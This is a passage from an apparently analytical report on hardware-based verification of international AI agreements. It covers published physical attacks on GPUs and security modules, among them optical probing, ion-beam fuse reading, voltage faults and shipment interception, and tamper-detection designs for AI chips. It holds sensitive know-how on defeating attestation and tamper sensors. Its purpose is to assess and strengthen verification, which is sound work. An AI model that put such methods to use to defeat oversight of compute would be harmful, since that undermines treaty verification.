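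Phone chips have a similar gap. Shepherd, Markantonakis and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* that the minimum standard for TEEs on phones covers an attacker who holds the device but has no special equipment.

Many optical attacks require stopping the chip's clock to keep the data still, so a chip can use a sensor to detect this and erase its keys. *Chypnosis* (2025) gets around such sensors by abruptly lowering the voltage to a level where circuits, including the sensors, stop working but memory cells keep their contents. The researchers then read the data on 28-nanometer FPGAs with a commercial microscope made for analyzing failed chips. A sensor is therefore of limited use if it runs on the same power supply as the circuits it protects.

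It is uncertain how well this would work on a GPU. The infrared light has a wavelength of about 1.3 micrometers, so the laser spot is larger than a transistor even on a 28-nanometer chip. An H100's transistors are packed far more densely, so the signals of many would overlap. The attacker would also have to find the few circuits that handle the identity key among 80 billion transistors. A state could spend months on that search, and would need to do it only once per GPU model.

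The links between dies in the same package may be an easier target. An H100 connects to its HBM through a layer of silicon beneath both, and some large FPGAs connect their dies the same way. *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024) tested one of these FPGAs and found the circuits that drive the links easier to probe with a laser than those elsewhere on the chip. AMD had treated these links as internal, but its *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* warns that someone who opens the package can read the unencrypted configuration from them. The advisory describes a mitigation that AMD believes prevents this.

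Nvidia seems to rely on the package in the same way to protect the H100's memory. The FPGA results suggest that a laboratory could read data on the links to that memory, but a host state would want to change the weights or firmware there, which would be harder.

### Ion beams and fuses

A focused ion beam can modify a chip with nanometer precision. An attacker can use it to cut a wire that carries an alarm signal, or to expose a buried wire and probe it.

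An ion beam can also read fuses, where AMD, Intel and Nvidia keep the secrets behind their attestation keys. The RP2350 uses antifuses, in which the manufacturer stores a 1 by breaking through a thin layer of insulation. Vendors had for years described this type of memory as highly secure, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from the security company IOActive, removed the layers above the antifuses and scanned them with an ion beam. The beam leaves an electric charge on the surface, which drains away where the insulation is broken, so those spots look different in the image.

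IOActive (2025) estimates that an attacker with the right equipment could read the RP2350's fuses within days. An ion beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but laboratories rent out time on theirs.

The method destroys the chip, which matters more for a GPU than for a microcontroller. Suppose the host state wants to hide 200 servers with eight GPUs each from a verifier that tracks every GPU. Reading all 1,600 identity keys would destroy 1,600 GPUs, worth about $48 million at $30,000 each. At three days per chip, the work would occupy 13 ion beam systems for a year. The host would then need other GPUs to replace the destroyed ones. A remote verifier would notice nothing, but an inspector who connected their own equipment to a replacement would get a signature from the wrong key.

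A state would accept that loss only if it had no better method. It would probably use the ion beam on just a few chips, destroying them to learn where the key is and when the chip uses it. That could help it develop an attack that leaves the other GPUs working. If the chips share any secret, as AMD's Milan processors share the key that protects their firmware, the state can obtain it by destroying one chip.

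### Interception and repair

States have secretly tampered with computer hardware before. An internal US National Security Agency document from 2010 describes how the agency intercepted shipments of routers and servers, installed surveillance devices, resealed the boxes with factory seals and sent them on. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in 2014 from Edward Snowden's collection.

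Researchers who propose ways of inspecting circuit boards often cite such cases, along with a disputed 2018 Bloomberg story about spy chips on server boards. In *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks*, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor find this troubling, partly because the researchers rarely consider whether the boards had a sound security design. The NSA document is still good evidence that a state can open a sealed product and reseal it without the recipient noticing.

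A host state doesn't need to intercept its own GPUs, but it could intercept equipment that the verifier ships into the country, such as memory modules that the verifier has checked and wants to seal in place. Inspectors would have to carry the equipment themselves or use seals that are much harder to copy than a factory's.

China also has an industry that repairs Nvidia GPUs that the United States bars Nvidia from selling there. Reuters reported in July 2025 that around a dozen small companies claimed to specialize in this work, mainly on the H100 and A100, and that one of them repaired up to 500 chips a month. Chinese workshops have also moved the GPUs from gaming cards onto new circuit boards with twice the original memory.

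This work involves removing large chips from their boards and soldering them back in working order. A host could use the same skill to move a GPU to a test board for a voltage attack and then return it to its server. An inspector would find it hard to tell that GPU from one that a workshop had legitimately repaired.

The ability to repair Nvidia GPUs doesn't show that anyone in China has extracted a key from one. A technician can replace a faulty memory chip without knowing anything about the security processors, and a repaired GPU still signs with its own identity key. Extracting a key requires fault-injection equipment or a failure-analysis laboratory, and people who understand the chip's startup code.

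## Sealed cryptographic modules: hardware built to resist its holder

Banks, certificate authorities and cloud companies keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM is a small computer that uses keys inside a sealed enclosure and doesn't release them. HSM makers assume that an attacker may have the device on a workbench, while server chip makers exclude most physical attacks from what they promise to resist. A numbered seal provides tamper evidence, which lets an inspector see afterwards that someone opened the device. Stronger HSMs add tamper response, which means they detect the attack themselves and immediately erase their keys.

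### The IBM 4758 and its successors

The best-known design is IBM's 4758, a card from the late 1990s that plugs into a server. Its processor and memory sit inside a flexible membrane printed with thin conductive lines that zigzag over the whole surface. IBM embedded the membrane in a chemically similar resin, so scraping or dissolving the resin is likely to damage the lines too. A circuit inside constantly checks the lines' electrical properties, and a drill that cuts a line or connects two of them sets off the alarm.

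The keys are in memory that loses its contents without power, so the alarm circuit can erase them by cutting the supply. An attacker might try to prevent the erasure by making the memory chips very cold, which lets them keep their contents for a while after losing power, or by exposing them to strong X-rays, which can leave memory cells stuck at their current values. The card therefore has temperature and radiation sensors. It also monitors its supply voltage to detect the kind of fault attack that broke AMD's Secure Processor.

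All of this needs power from the day the card leaves the factory, including in the warehouse and in transit, so the card carries batteries. If they run out, the keys are lost. An unusual environment can also cause the keys to be lost. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the HP Atalla Ax160, another HSM, treats any temperature below −20 °C or above 100 °C as tampering.

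The usual response to tampering is to erase the keys, but a designer could go further. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of tamper protection for AI accelerators, lists charged capacitors that destroy circuits with a burst of voltage, one-time-programmable bits and, as an experimental idea, a tiny charge of nanothermite.

### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The United States certifies cryptographic modules under NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-3* standard, which has four security levels. The table follows a summary by the security-testing company atsec (2019).

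| Level | Physical protection required |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering |
| 3 | Tamper detection and response on covers and doors, a strong enclosure or coating, protection against direct probing |
| 4 | Tamper detection and response around the whole module, protection against fault injection |

AMD's *Physical Security* explains that a level 3 module must also either have features that protect it from abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests showing that it stays secure under them. At level 4 the features are compulsory. When a module detects tampering, it must immediately erase all its unprotected secrets.

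The two levels can look very different in practice. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) compares the HSM for Amazon's key management service, which had level 3 physical security, with IBM's 4767, certified at level 4. Amazon's module had a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch inside that erased the keys when triggered. A switch under the cover may not detect a hole drilled somewhere else. IBM's card, like the 4758, had a mesh around the whole module.

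A certificate is good evidence that a module blocks the obvious attacks, because an independent laboratory has checked it against published requirements. It doesn't measure how much time or money an attacker would need, and NIST calls its security levels "qualitative". The international standard behind FIPS 140-3 is meant for settings from a guarded facility to "a completely unprotected location" (ISO/IEC, 2020), so level 4 does account for an attacker who is alone with the module. But a state can practice on spare copies, as it could with GPUs, while a test laboratory has a few samples and a commercial deadline.

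Common Criteria, the other main certification scheme, comes closer to what a treaty verifier wants to know. Its evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. Even its highest rating describes resistance only to the attacks that evaluators know and try, and a state laboratory may have unpublished ones.

### Attacks that never touched the enclosure

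Staat and colleagues knew of no public, successful attack on a state-of-the-art HSM in real use. They say that manufacturers still tend to keep designs secret and that most evaluation happens inside companies. The lack of published breaks is therefore weaker evidence of security for HSMs than it would be for SGX, which many university groups have attacked.

Cheaper devices with tamper response have failed. In 2008, researchers at the University of Cambridge defeated two widely used models of payment terminal, the devices on which shoppers enter their PINs. They used a needle or a bent paper clip to reach an unprotected data line, from which they could read card details and PINs. This did not disturb the sensors, which worked as designed but did not cover the path to the line.

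The best-documented attack on the 4758 used the card's own commands. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, also at Cambridge, attacked a card running IBM's software for cash machines. The software could encrypt a test pattern under a key without revealing the key. Searching for one of its older 56-bit DES keys was expensive, but the attackers had the card produce 16,384 keys and needed to find only one, which made the search about 16,384 times as fast.

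After about 20 minutes of access to the card, they ran the search for about two days on a $995 circuit board. Once they knew one key that the card accepted for exporting other keys, they could make it export the rest encrypted under that key. They needed one of the permissions that a bank gives to trusted staff, but they didn't have to get past the mesh or sensors. The card's level 4 certificate was still accurate, because it covered the hardware and startup code but not the cash-machine software. IBM fixed the software within months.

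A second Cambridge attack, published in 2003, needed only yes-or-no answers. To check a PIN, a bank's HSM computes the correct PIN from the account number, using a conversion table that the caller supplies. Suppose the PIN is 3835. The attacker supplies a table that turns every 3 into a 1 and every other digit into a 0, then submits 0000 as the PIN. The module rejects it, so the PIN contains a 3. In the same test for 4, the module accepts 0000, so the PIN has no 4. Further tables reveal the order of the digits. The attack needed about 15 guesses on average, compared with about 5,000 for random guessing.

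In 2019, researchers at Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, described a complete takeover of a commercial HSM through flaws in its software. They extracted all of the module's secrets without logging in. An error in how the module checked firmware signatures would also have let them install altered firmware that survived later updates.

These attacks matter for attestation because a sealed module in the host state would take its commands from the host, which could try combinations of them for years. BadFuse similarly used AMD's legitimate fuse-burning function to learn the root seed. A module with three or four simple commands would be much easier for both states to check than one with hundreds, as the banking software had.

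A module also can't protect data after it leaves. Staat and colleagues mention attacks on the TPM, the security chip in some PCs. In its simplest configuration, the TPM sends the disk-encryption key over the motherboard to the processor, and the attackers recorded the key on the way. Likewise, a module with a sealed attestation key would sign a false measurement if it received that measurement from a processor the host had corrupted.

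### Enclosures that generate their own key

Batteries limit how long a module lasts, and the module has to monitor for tampering all that time. O'Gara and colleagues suggest replacing them with physical unclonable functions (PUFs). A PUF turns small, random manufacturing differences into a number that nobody can reproduce in a copy. If the enclosure is the PUF, the module can measure it at startup, compute a key from the result and use the key to decrypt everything else. With the power off, the key doesn't exist anywhere. An attacker who tears the enclosure changes the measurements and gets the wrong key.

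Garb and colleagues worked with an envelope about 18.5 by 9 centimeters and 0.3 millimeters thick, which wraps around a whole circuit board. It has two layers of 16 copper lines, separated by plastic. Wherever lines cross, they store a little electric charge, and the amount varies slightly between crossings. Comparing the crossings in pairs gives 128 values, which together contain at most 560 bits of randomness. Measuring the whole envelope takes 50 milliseconds.

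Noise and temperature changes also alter the readings. Each reading is a whole number between −10,000 and 10,000, and one scheme divides this range into 40 intervals of 500. For example, a crossing might read 1,180 at the factory, in the interval from 1,000 to 1,500. The module stores a correction of +70, which moves the reading to the middle of the interval. If noise raises the next reading to 1,300, the corrected value is 1,370, still in the same interval. If the device heats up to 60 °C and the reading rises by 700, the corrected value is 1,950, which falls in the next interval. The key would then be wrong even though nobody has touched the envelope.

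The module needs an error-correcting code to repair the effects of heat. A hole 0.3 millimeters wide cuts at least two lines and destroys about 80 of the 560 bits. A code strong enough to correct for heat might also repair this damage, which would let the attacker get the key.

Garb and colleagues measured how heat and drilling change the readings, then chose an error-correcting code that corrects the changes from heat but not those from drilling. Drilling disrupts whole groups of readings at once and shifts them further than heat does. In their simulation, an attacker who had drilled through the envelope still faced about as much work as guessing a 100-bit key.

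Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, asked how large such an enclosure has to be in principle. They found that in one practical scenario with eight intervals per value, 128-bit security needs at least 459 values. The envelope has 128 values but uses finer intervals, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They also proved that earlier schemes either leak information through their stored corrections or fall short of their target security level.

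By their calculations, 1,400 values are enough if the attack destroys at least 18 percent of them, or 36 percent if the attacker can measure the remaining values in finer, analog detail. A 0.3-millimeter hole in Garb and colleagues' envelope destroys about 14 percent of the bits, which might be too few for full protection.

Garb and colleagues say that lasers can drill smaller holes, a few tens of micrometers wide, and that error correction can't defend against those. The attacker would still have to get a probe through. The thinnest commercial needles have short tips and wider shafts, so a thicker casing and a layer of resin would keep most of them from reaching the circuits. That is a reasonable defense against commercial equipment, but a state could have its own probes made.

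The key also exists in ordinary memory while the module is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that deriving the key again might take seconds, too slow to catch some attacks on a running device. It recommends adding sensors that respond within milliseconds. Such a module could do without a battery while switched off, but would need an alarm like the 4758's whenever it is on.

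Staat and colleagues cite a proposal by Götte and Scheuermann to avoid fragile meshes by spinning the whole HSM at more than 500 revolutions a minute, which makes it hard to hold a probe against anything inside.

### Listening for changes inside a server

A mesh is hard to wrap around a whole server, which has fans, cables and air openings and which technicians must be able to open for repairs. Staat and colleagues tried radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits to another, and the received signal depends on reflections from everything in the case. The system records this pattern when the server is known to be intact and raises an alarm if a later pattern differs too much. After a legitimate repair, the owner can record a new reference pattern.

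To test this, a robot pushed metal needles through holes in the lid of a working Dell server. Over ten days, with the processors alternating between idle and full load, it inserted a 1-millimeter needle 40 millimeters deep at 117 positions. With the threshold set so that normal operation never caused an alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of those positions. A version built from radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

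The 117 positions were the ones that the antennas covered well, out of 170 that the needle could reach. Most of the rest were in a part of the server that the antennas covered poorly, and monitoring it would have required more antennas. Detection was also poor within about a centimeter of the case's walls. The mainboard sits close to the bottom of the server, so someone working from below might reach its underside undetected. Staat and colleagues didn't test plastic needles, which radio waves pass through and which could carry a very thin wire.

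Anti-tamper radio detects an intrusion by the change it causes in a radio pattern, and its designers assumed that an attacker couldn't work out that change in advance. A host state with hundreds of identical servers could buy or set aside one more, install the same antennas, measure the change and then transmit a signal that cancels it out. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) found in a simulation based on real measurements that this attack would probably work.

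Their defense is a panel inside the case with 64 small reflectors, each of which can switch between two ways of reflecting the signal, giving 2⁶⁴ possible settings. The needle's effect on the pattern depends on the setting, so an attacker who doesn't know the setting can't prepare the right signal and has to send an average one. With this average signal, fewer than 10 percent of needle insertions went undetected at the best frequencies. Security now depends on keeping the setting secret, which should be easier than keeping the inside of a commercial server secret.

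Fans are a more ordinary problem. In one series of tests with a narrow radio band and random panel settings, a system calibrated with the fan off gave a false alarm in 83 percent of readings once the fan was running. Raising the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of needle insertions. Choosing a panel setting that is insensitive to the fan cut the false alarms to 2.4 percent without the higher threshold. That is still far too many, because a system taking four readings a second would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. Recalibrating with the fan running removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 22.8 percent of the insertions.

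False alarms would be a problem under a treaty because each one erases a server's keys, and the verifier then has to send someone to check the server before trusting it again. If false alarms are common, the host can plausibly claim that an alarm caused by its tampering was false. Radio detection also needs constant power, and Staat and colleagues say the system must treat any interruption as a break-in.

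### AMD's Versal TR

In November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR devices, which have some of this protection built in. They combine processor cores with FPGA circuits and are meant for uses including defense systems, data-center networks and financial equipment. AMD bonds a second die to the back of the main one, where an attacker could otherwise look into the chip with infrared light. According to TechRadar, sensors on the second die cover the entire back, and the chip will not boot if someone tampers with that die or removes it.

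AMD also describes a "cryptographic binding" between the two dies without explaining it. TechRadar guesses that each sensor die works only with its own main die, which would stop an attacker from fitting a replacement. The chips also get an improved detector for voltage faults and a new one for faults on two supply lines at once. Researchers reported a voltage attack on one of AMD's Zen 4 desktop processors in 2025.

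Refusing to boot should work well against optical probing, which needs a running chip. It would help less against an attacker who takes a dead chip apart and reads its fuses with an ion beam, as IOActive did with the RP2350. The binding might help against this second attack if the main die needs a secret from the sensor die to decrypt its keys, since the attacker would then have to recover secrets from both dies.

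In 2017, the French research institute CEA-Leti presented a shield for the back of a chip, made of a metal track inside a polymer layer. Such shields have been expensive and have usually needed a custom design for each chip, but AMD is offering its shielded Versal TR chips as catalog parts. Each has an ordinary counterpart with the same circuits and footprint, so customers can develop on the ordinary chip and switch to the shielded one later.

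Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and no outsider can test the protection before then. AMD says that "tamper-resistant" doesn't mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection applies only to specified attack methods. It says the product documentation lists those methods, but the product page has no public link to it. The announcement doesn't cover AMD's server processors, for which physical attacks remain out of scope.

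## What a data-center GPU would need against the state that hosts it

A data-center GPU is much harder to seal than a cryptographic module, which holds a few keys, runs a short list of commands and fits on a card. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, its successor the B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and both need fast links to the GPUs around them. Most research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and microcontrollers, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, and engineers have done little to test the known techniques on AI chips.

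### Requirements from the published attacks

The table takes the attacks one by one. The last column covers Nvidia's data-center GPUs, because outside researchers have studied those most closely.

| Attack | What would defeat it or raise its cost | Publicly documented in a shipping GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Bus watching | Encryption with a counter, so that the same data never looks the same twice, or memory inside the chip package | Partly. HBM is inside the package and PCIe traffic has counters, but HBM encryption is unsettled |
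| Write dropping | Freshness, with counters whose root stays on the die | For PCIe messages, not for HBM |
| Voltage faults | Voltage sensors on the die, and startup code that withstands several faults | No. Nvidia claims countermeasures only for its newer Tegra chips |
| Firmware rollback | A minimum version in fuses that firmware can raise but never lower, and key fuses that nothing can write to | The H100 appears to have rollback protection of unknown strength |
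| Fuse reading | A key that the chip computes from several physical sources, and no secret shared between chips | No. Nvidia burns an identity key into each GPU's fuses |
| Backside probing | A shield on the back of the die, with sensors on their own power supply | No. AMD's shielded Versal TR is a different kind of chip and isn't on sale yet |
| Report borrowing | A GPU signature over its own session with the virtual machine, and an inventory that ties each GPU to a server | Each GPU has its own identity, but Nvidia's documents of August 2025 describe no such signature |

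A "no" means only that no public document describes the feature. A verifier couldn't count on an undocumented defense without testing it.

The entry on rollback comes from Scher and Thiergart (2024), *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check compliance with AI treaties. They think the H100's rollback protection is probably too weak for this purpose and that a treaty could need new chips. Nobody has published an attack on that protection, so this is a judgment.

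*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more pessimistic about AI chips in general. It says that Nvidia's GPUs lack a dedicated security module and have only the GPU System Processor, which also does other jobs. That doesn't fit the H100, in which Gu and colleagues found two more processors for security. The paper's criticism of testing is better founded, because chip makers rarely hire leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and Nvidia says it has no program that pays people for reporting flaws.

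### Measuring the weights inside the GPU

Filling in every row of the table would still leave the verifier dependent on the CPU for the hash of the weights.

The GPU could measure the weights itself. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which each chip occasionally takes a snapshot of the weights in its memory, hashes it and signs the result. They rate its feasibility as medium, within one to five years. The existing GPU System Processor may be suitable because, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, it can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Nvidia might therefore be able to add the function with a firmware update, which only Nvidia could sign.

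For the treaty server, it could work like this:

1. The verifier sends a challenge to each GPU. The host passes it on but can't change the answer.
2. The GPU's own processor hashes the part of HBM that holds the weights and signs the hash together with the challenge.
3. The verifier compares the hash with the one that both states calculated beforehand.

Before the third step, the two states would need to prepare a separate hash for each GPU's share of the model, since a large model is spread over several GPUs. They would need new hashes whenever the software changed how the model's numbers are laid out in memory.

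A forged CPU quote would no longer help the host, but a decoy model would. If the agreed model takes up 40 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, the host could load it, leave it untouched and train another model in the other 40, and every hash would still be correct.

To rule this out, the GPU would also have to measure the programs it runs and refuse any that the two states haven't approved. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such a list as medium, in two to five years. They rate the feasibility of instead blocking only the calculations typical of training as low, and perhaps impossible, because inference uses very similar ones.

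The host could also swap the weights between two challenges. Frequent hashing would make this harder, but while all 80 gigabytes could be read from HBM in about 27 milliseconds, a small processor that hashes one gigabyte a second would need 80 seconds. The GPU's main cores are faster, but they run programs that the host supplies. It would be simpler to hash the weights once and then have the memory controller block writes to them until the next reset.

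For GPUs already in use, Petrie and Aarne suggest a separate device in a PCIe slot that reads the HBM directly. Nvidia supports such access for other companies' devices, but its confidential mode currently blocks it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake the data on the way, because it passes through several components. Under a treaty, the host owns all of those components.

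No shipping GPU is documented to attest the model weights loaded on it. If one did, the verifier could stop relying on Intel's and AMD's keys, but attestation would depend entirely on the GPU's identity key and startup code.

### What on-package memory changes

HBM has no slot for boards like those used in TEE.fail and DDRop, so the host would have to open the package, keep the GPU working and find a way to change the data inside.

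A state might replace a whole memory stack with one that discards chosen writes, which would require its own HBM industry or a cooperative supplier. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing the components, so that they compare identifiers and don't work in a new combination. An identifier that the attacker can copy wouldn't be enough, so each stack would need its own secret key.

Encrypting HBM would make both reading and tampering harder. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100, assuming that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes about 75 simple operations:

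share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)

PCIe carries 128 gigabytes a second, which gives about 0.5 percent. NVLink carries 900, which gives about 3 percent, and HBM carries 3,000, which gives about 11 percent. The percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates, and special circuits could lower them, but the gap between them is a reason for a manufacturer to encrypt the outside links first.

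The estimate leaves out freshness protection, which would keep the host from replaying old memory contents. An 8-byte counter for every 64-byte block would use 10 of the H100's 80 gigabytes, not counting the tree that protects the counters. But the weights don't change during inference, so a single counter could cover all of them. The rest of the memory holds intermediate results, and a host would probably gain little by replaying those. A designer who cared only about the treaty could therefore get most of the benefit with a small part of the overhead.

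The thin layer of silicon that connects the GPU to its memory stacks could also do some checking. (This layer is also called an interposer, but it is part of the product and unrelated to the attackers' boards.) *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs in which circuits in this layer decide which chip may use which part of the shared memory. The checks slowed a 64-core processor design by about 4 percent. A trusted factory could make the layer with older technology, which would help if two states had to agree on the factory. But the designs defend against a malicious chip inside the package, and they would need more work to stop someone who probes the package from outside.

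### Heat, cables and repairs

An enclosure that detects drilling would make all the physical attacks harder at once, but the heat has to get out. A layer between the chip and its cooling plate makes the chip hotter by

ΔT = P × t / (k × A)

where P is the power, t the thickness of the layer, k how well the material conducts heat and A the area. Take the 0.3-millimeter envelope that Garb and colleagues tested, and treat it as ordinary plastic with a k of 0.2 watts per meter and degree. The B200's two dies cover roughly 1,600 square millimeters and give off 1,200 watts. The chip would run 1,125 °C hotter, so it would destroy itself long before it got there. Even a film a hundredth of a millimeter thick would add 38 °C. Silicon conducts heat several hundred times better than plastic, and a silicon layer 0.3 millimeters thick would add only about 2 °C, plus whatever the bond adds. A second die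 on the back, as AMD plans for Versal TR, therefore looks like a better model for GPUs than a wrapped membrane.

The other possibility is to put the boundary outside the cooling plate. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

- Air could pass through a metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, with radio sensing to check that the foam is intact.
- Pipes could carry coolant through the boundary.
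- Coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside and give up its heat through a wall at the boundary.

Eight B200s produce 9.6 kilowatts of heat. Removing it with a 10 °C rise in coolant temperature takes about 14 liters of water a minute or 800 liters of air a second. Air cooling would need very large openings for a security enclosure, and fans have already caused problems for radio sensing in a single server. A closed loop is the best of the three cooling options for security because no coolant enters from outside.

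Cables are a smaller problem. Blackwell encrypts both NVLink and PCIe, so someone who taps a cable outside the enclosure sees only ciphertext. The same encryption hinders the verifier. One proposal for monitoring data centers is to record samples of the traffic between GPUs and compare them with the declared work, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that this works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the verifier has the key. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a trusted component inside the enclosure on the only path in or out, where it can see the data before encryption. The power supply also crosses the boundary, so the regulators that set the chip's voltage should be inside. Otherwise, a host could attack through the wiring, as VoltPillager did.

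The best size for the enclosure depends on repairs. Larger enclosures are easier to design because they can follow standard rack sizes instead of fitting one particular GPU. But if 2 percent of GPUs fail each year, an enclosure of eight has a 15 percent chance of at least one failure within a year, and a rack of 72 has a 77 percent chance. If nobody may open the rack, it needs spare GPUs. Petrie and Aarne think this is feasible when every GPU connects through central switches, as in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, and harder in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip interferes with routing data between the others.

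If the rack does have to be opened, the verifier needs someone present. A break-in also exposes 72 GPUs at once instead of one.

### Alarms in transit and false alarms

The alarm has to be active when the GPU leaves the factory, because otherwise the host could open the GPU before starting the server. O'Gara and colleagues propose keeping chips powered during shipping, as shippers do with refrigerated goods, possibly with batteries as a backup. If a crate were held in customs until its power ran out, the GPUs would arrive with their keys erased. Enclosures that derive their key from their own physical properties avoid this problem, but they detect damage only when someone next switches the GPU on.

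Once the GPUs are running, some alarms will be false. Suppose that each alarm destroys the GPU and that 0.1 percent of GPUs have a false alarm each year. A fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 a year. At $30,000 each, this would cost $3 million a year for a fleet worth $3 billion, which a government could accept. If eight GPUs shared an enclosure and an alarm from any one destroyed them all, the loss would be about 800 GPUs, or $24 million, a year.

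Reaching 0.1 percent would be difficult, though. A radio sensor that takes four readings a second takes about 126 million a year. To stay at 0.1 percent, it could raise only one false alarm in 126 billion readings. Without recalibration, the best setting that Shaygan Tabar and colleagues found for a server with its fan running gave false alarms in 2.4 percent of readings. A real system would combine many readings before acting, which would reduce false alarms but slow its response.

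Two other problems concern trust more than money, and the average doesn't capture either. Many false alarms may happen at once, because a cooling failure could overheat thousands of GPUs in the same hour. A host state would also hesitate to install hardware that might destroy a data center by accident, or that a foreign government might learn to trigger on purpose.

False alarms would also help the host hide tampering. With 100 expected each year, the count would normally vary by about ten, so a host could ruin ten GPUs a year while practicing an attack and the total would look ordinary. The verifier would have to examine every dead GPU for signs of drilling or chemicals.

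A GPU may not need to be destroyed when its tamper alarm goes off. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification. They want permanent disablement only for promises about the future, because the owner might openly break the enclosure and keep using the GPU. If a training ban relies on attestation, the alarm could erase the GPU's keys instead. A false alarm would then require an inspector's visit but would not destroy the GPU. Each GPU would regularly signal that nothing was wrong, and the verifier would investigate any that went silent.

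O'Gara and colleagues mention an intermediate response, deleting the calibration data that a chip's fast connections need. The GPU would then be useless for large training runs until the manufacturer restored the data. But Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might need to obtain the calibration procedure only once, perhaps from one disloyal employee, to restore all its GPUs.

### How feasible people think it is

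Scher and Thiergart give the most direct estimates, which they call rough and base on the literature and conversations with experts. They rate the feasibility of tamper-evident chips as high in one to five years, and that of tamper-proof chips as medium over the same period.

Scher and Thiergart call a chip "tamper-proof" if it loses its capabilities when someone tampers with it, but O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word for measures that make tampering impossible within the budget of any relevant attacker. An engineering team could plausibly build a chip that meets the first definition in five years. That chip would meet the second only if its tamper detection worked against a state's best laboratory, and the survey's rating isn't evidence of that.

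Researchers who have worked on the designs are cautious about whether they could resist a state. Petrie and Aarne write that states can likely compromise the best enclosures available today, and that the cost for each further device is hard to estimate. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the same series, says the devices would have to resist tampering "even from state-level adversaries" and that several technical problems remain. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2025), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list tamper-resistant hardware among the unsolved problems, without claiming that these can be solved.

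*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, and it cites an expert who said that researchers had broken every hardware security module they got their hands on. The expert's claim is hard to reconcile with Petrie and Aarne, who count four devices on sale with the top FIPS 140 rating and know of no public break of any of them. The expert may have meant a broader class of devices, since the example given is a graduate student who broke Intel's certified Trusted Platform Module with a laptop in 2020, and that attack didn't involve getting through a sealed enclosure.

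None of these estimates is based on a finished GPU enclosure that outsiders have tried to break. The optimists extrapolate from small modules, and the pessimists from chips that were not designed to resist attacks by their owners. I find the pessimists' evidence somewhat more relevant to current GPUs, and the optimists' more relevant to what a well-funded program could build.

### New chips and existing fleets

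Protection built into the GPU is the hardest to remove but takes the longest to deploy. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older GPUs would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being important for the most advanced AI models, as newer ones came to make up nearly all of the computing power. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the estimate was published, protected chips would take over between early 2029 and early 2033.

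The estimate assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, old GPUs matter for longer. A treaty could slow growth, and a host that wanted to train in secret could use older GPUs in larger numbers. Replacing older GPUs early would be expensive, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

Retrofits avoid most of that cost. Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor added to existing chips could be ready in less than two years, not counting mass production. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is a promising place for it, since data going to other servers already passes through the card and operators can swap the card out. A plug-in management module would be easier to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, and a host could feed it false readings.

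A retrofit can't repair the GPU's own attestation. The host has had these GPUs for years and may already have copied their identity keys, and an enclosure fitted today wouldn't undo that. The verifier would have to rely on a new key in the added device. The enclosure would then have to keep that device attached to the right GPU. Otherwise, the host could connect the device to a GPU doing permitted work while using another GPU for training.

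*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives another reason to prefer separate devices. A GPU maker has to trade security against speed and release dates, while a monitoring device can be slow, simple and open to inspection by both states. But the device observes the GPU from outside, so it might miss a modest amount of hidden computing. Close monitoring could also require one device per GPU, which means millions of devices. Sensors for whole racks would be cheaper but less precise.

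### Time, cost and the chance of being noticed

No published work shows hardware that a state could never break, so a treaty that demanded it would never be satisfied. A verifier could instead specify at least how long an attack must take on each GPU and how likely the attack must be to leave evidence.

For the time, suppose that the host wants to hide 200 servers with eight GPUs each, that it has to extract a key from all 1,600, and that it can run 50 laboratories at once. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in use for about three years. To keep the laboratories busy for that long, each GPU would have to take

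50 laboratories × 1,095 days / 1,600 GPUs ≈ 34 days

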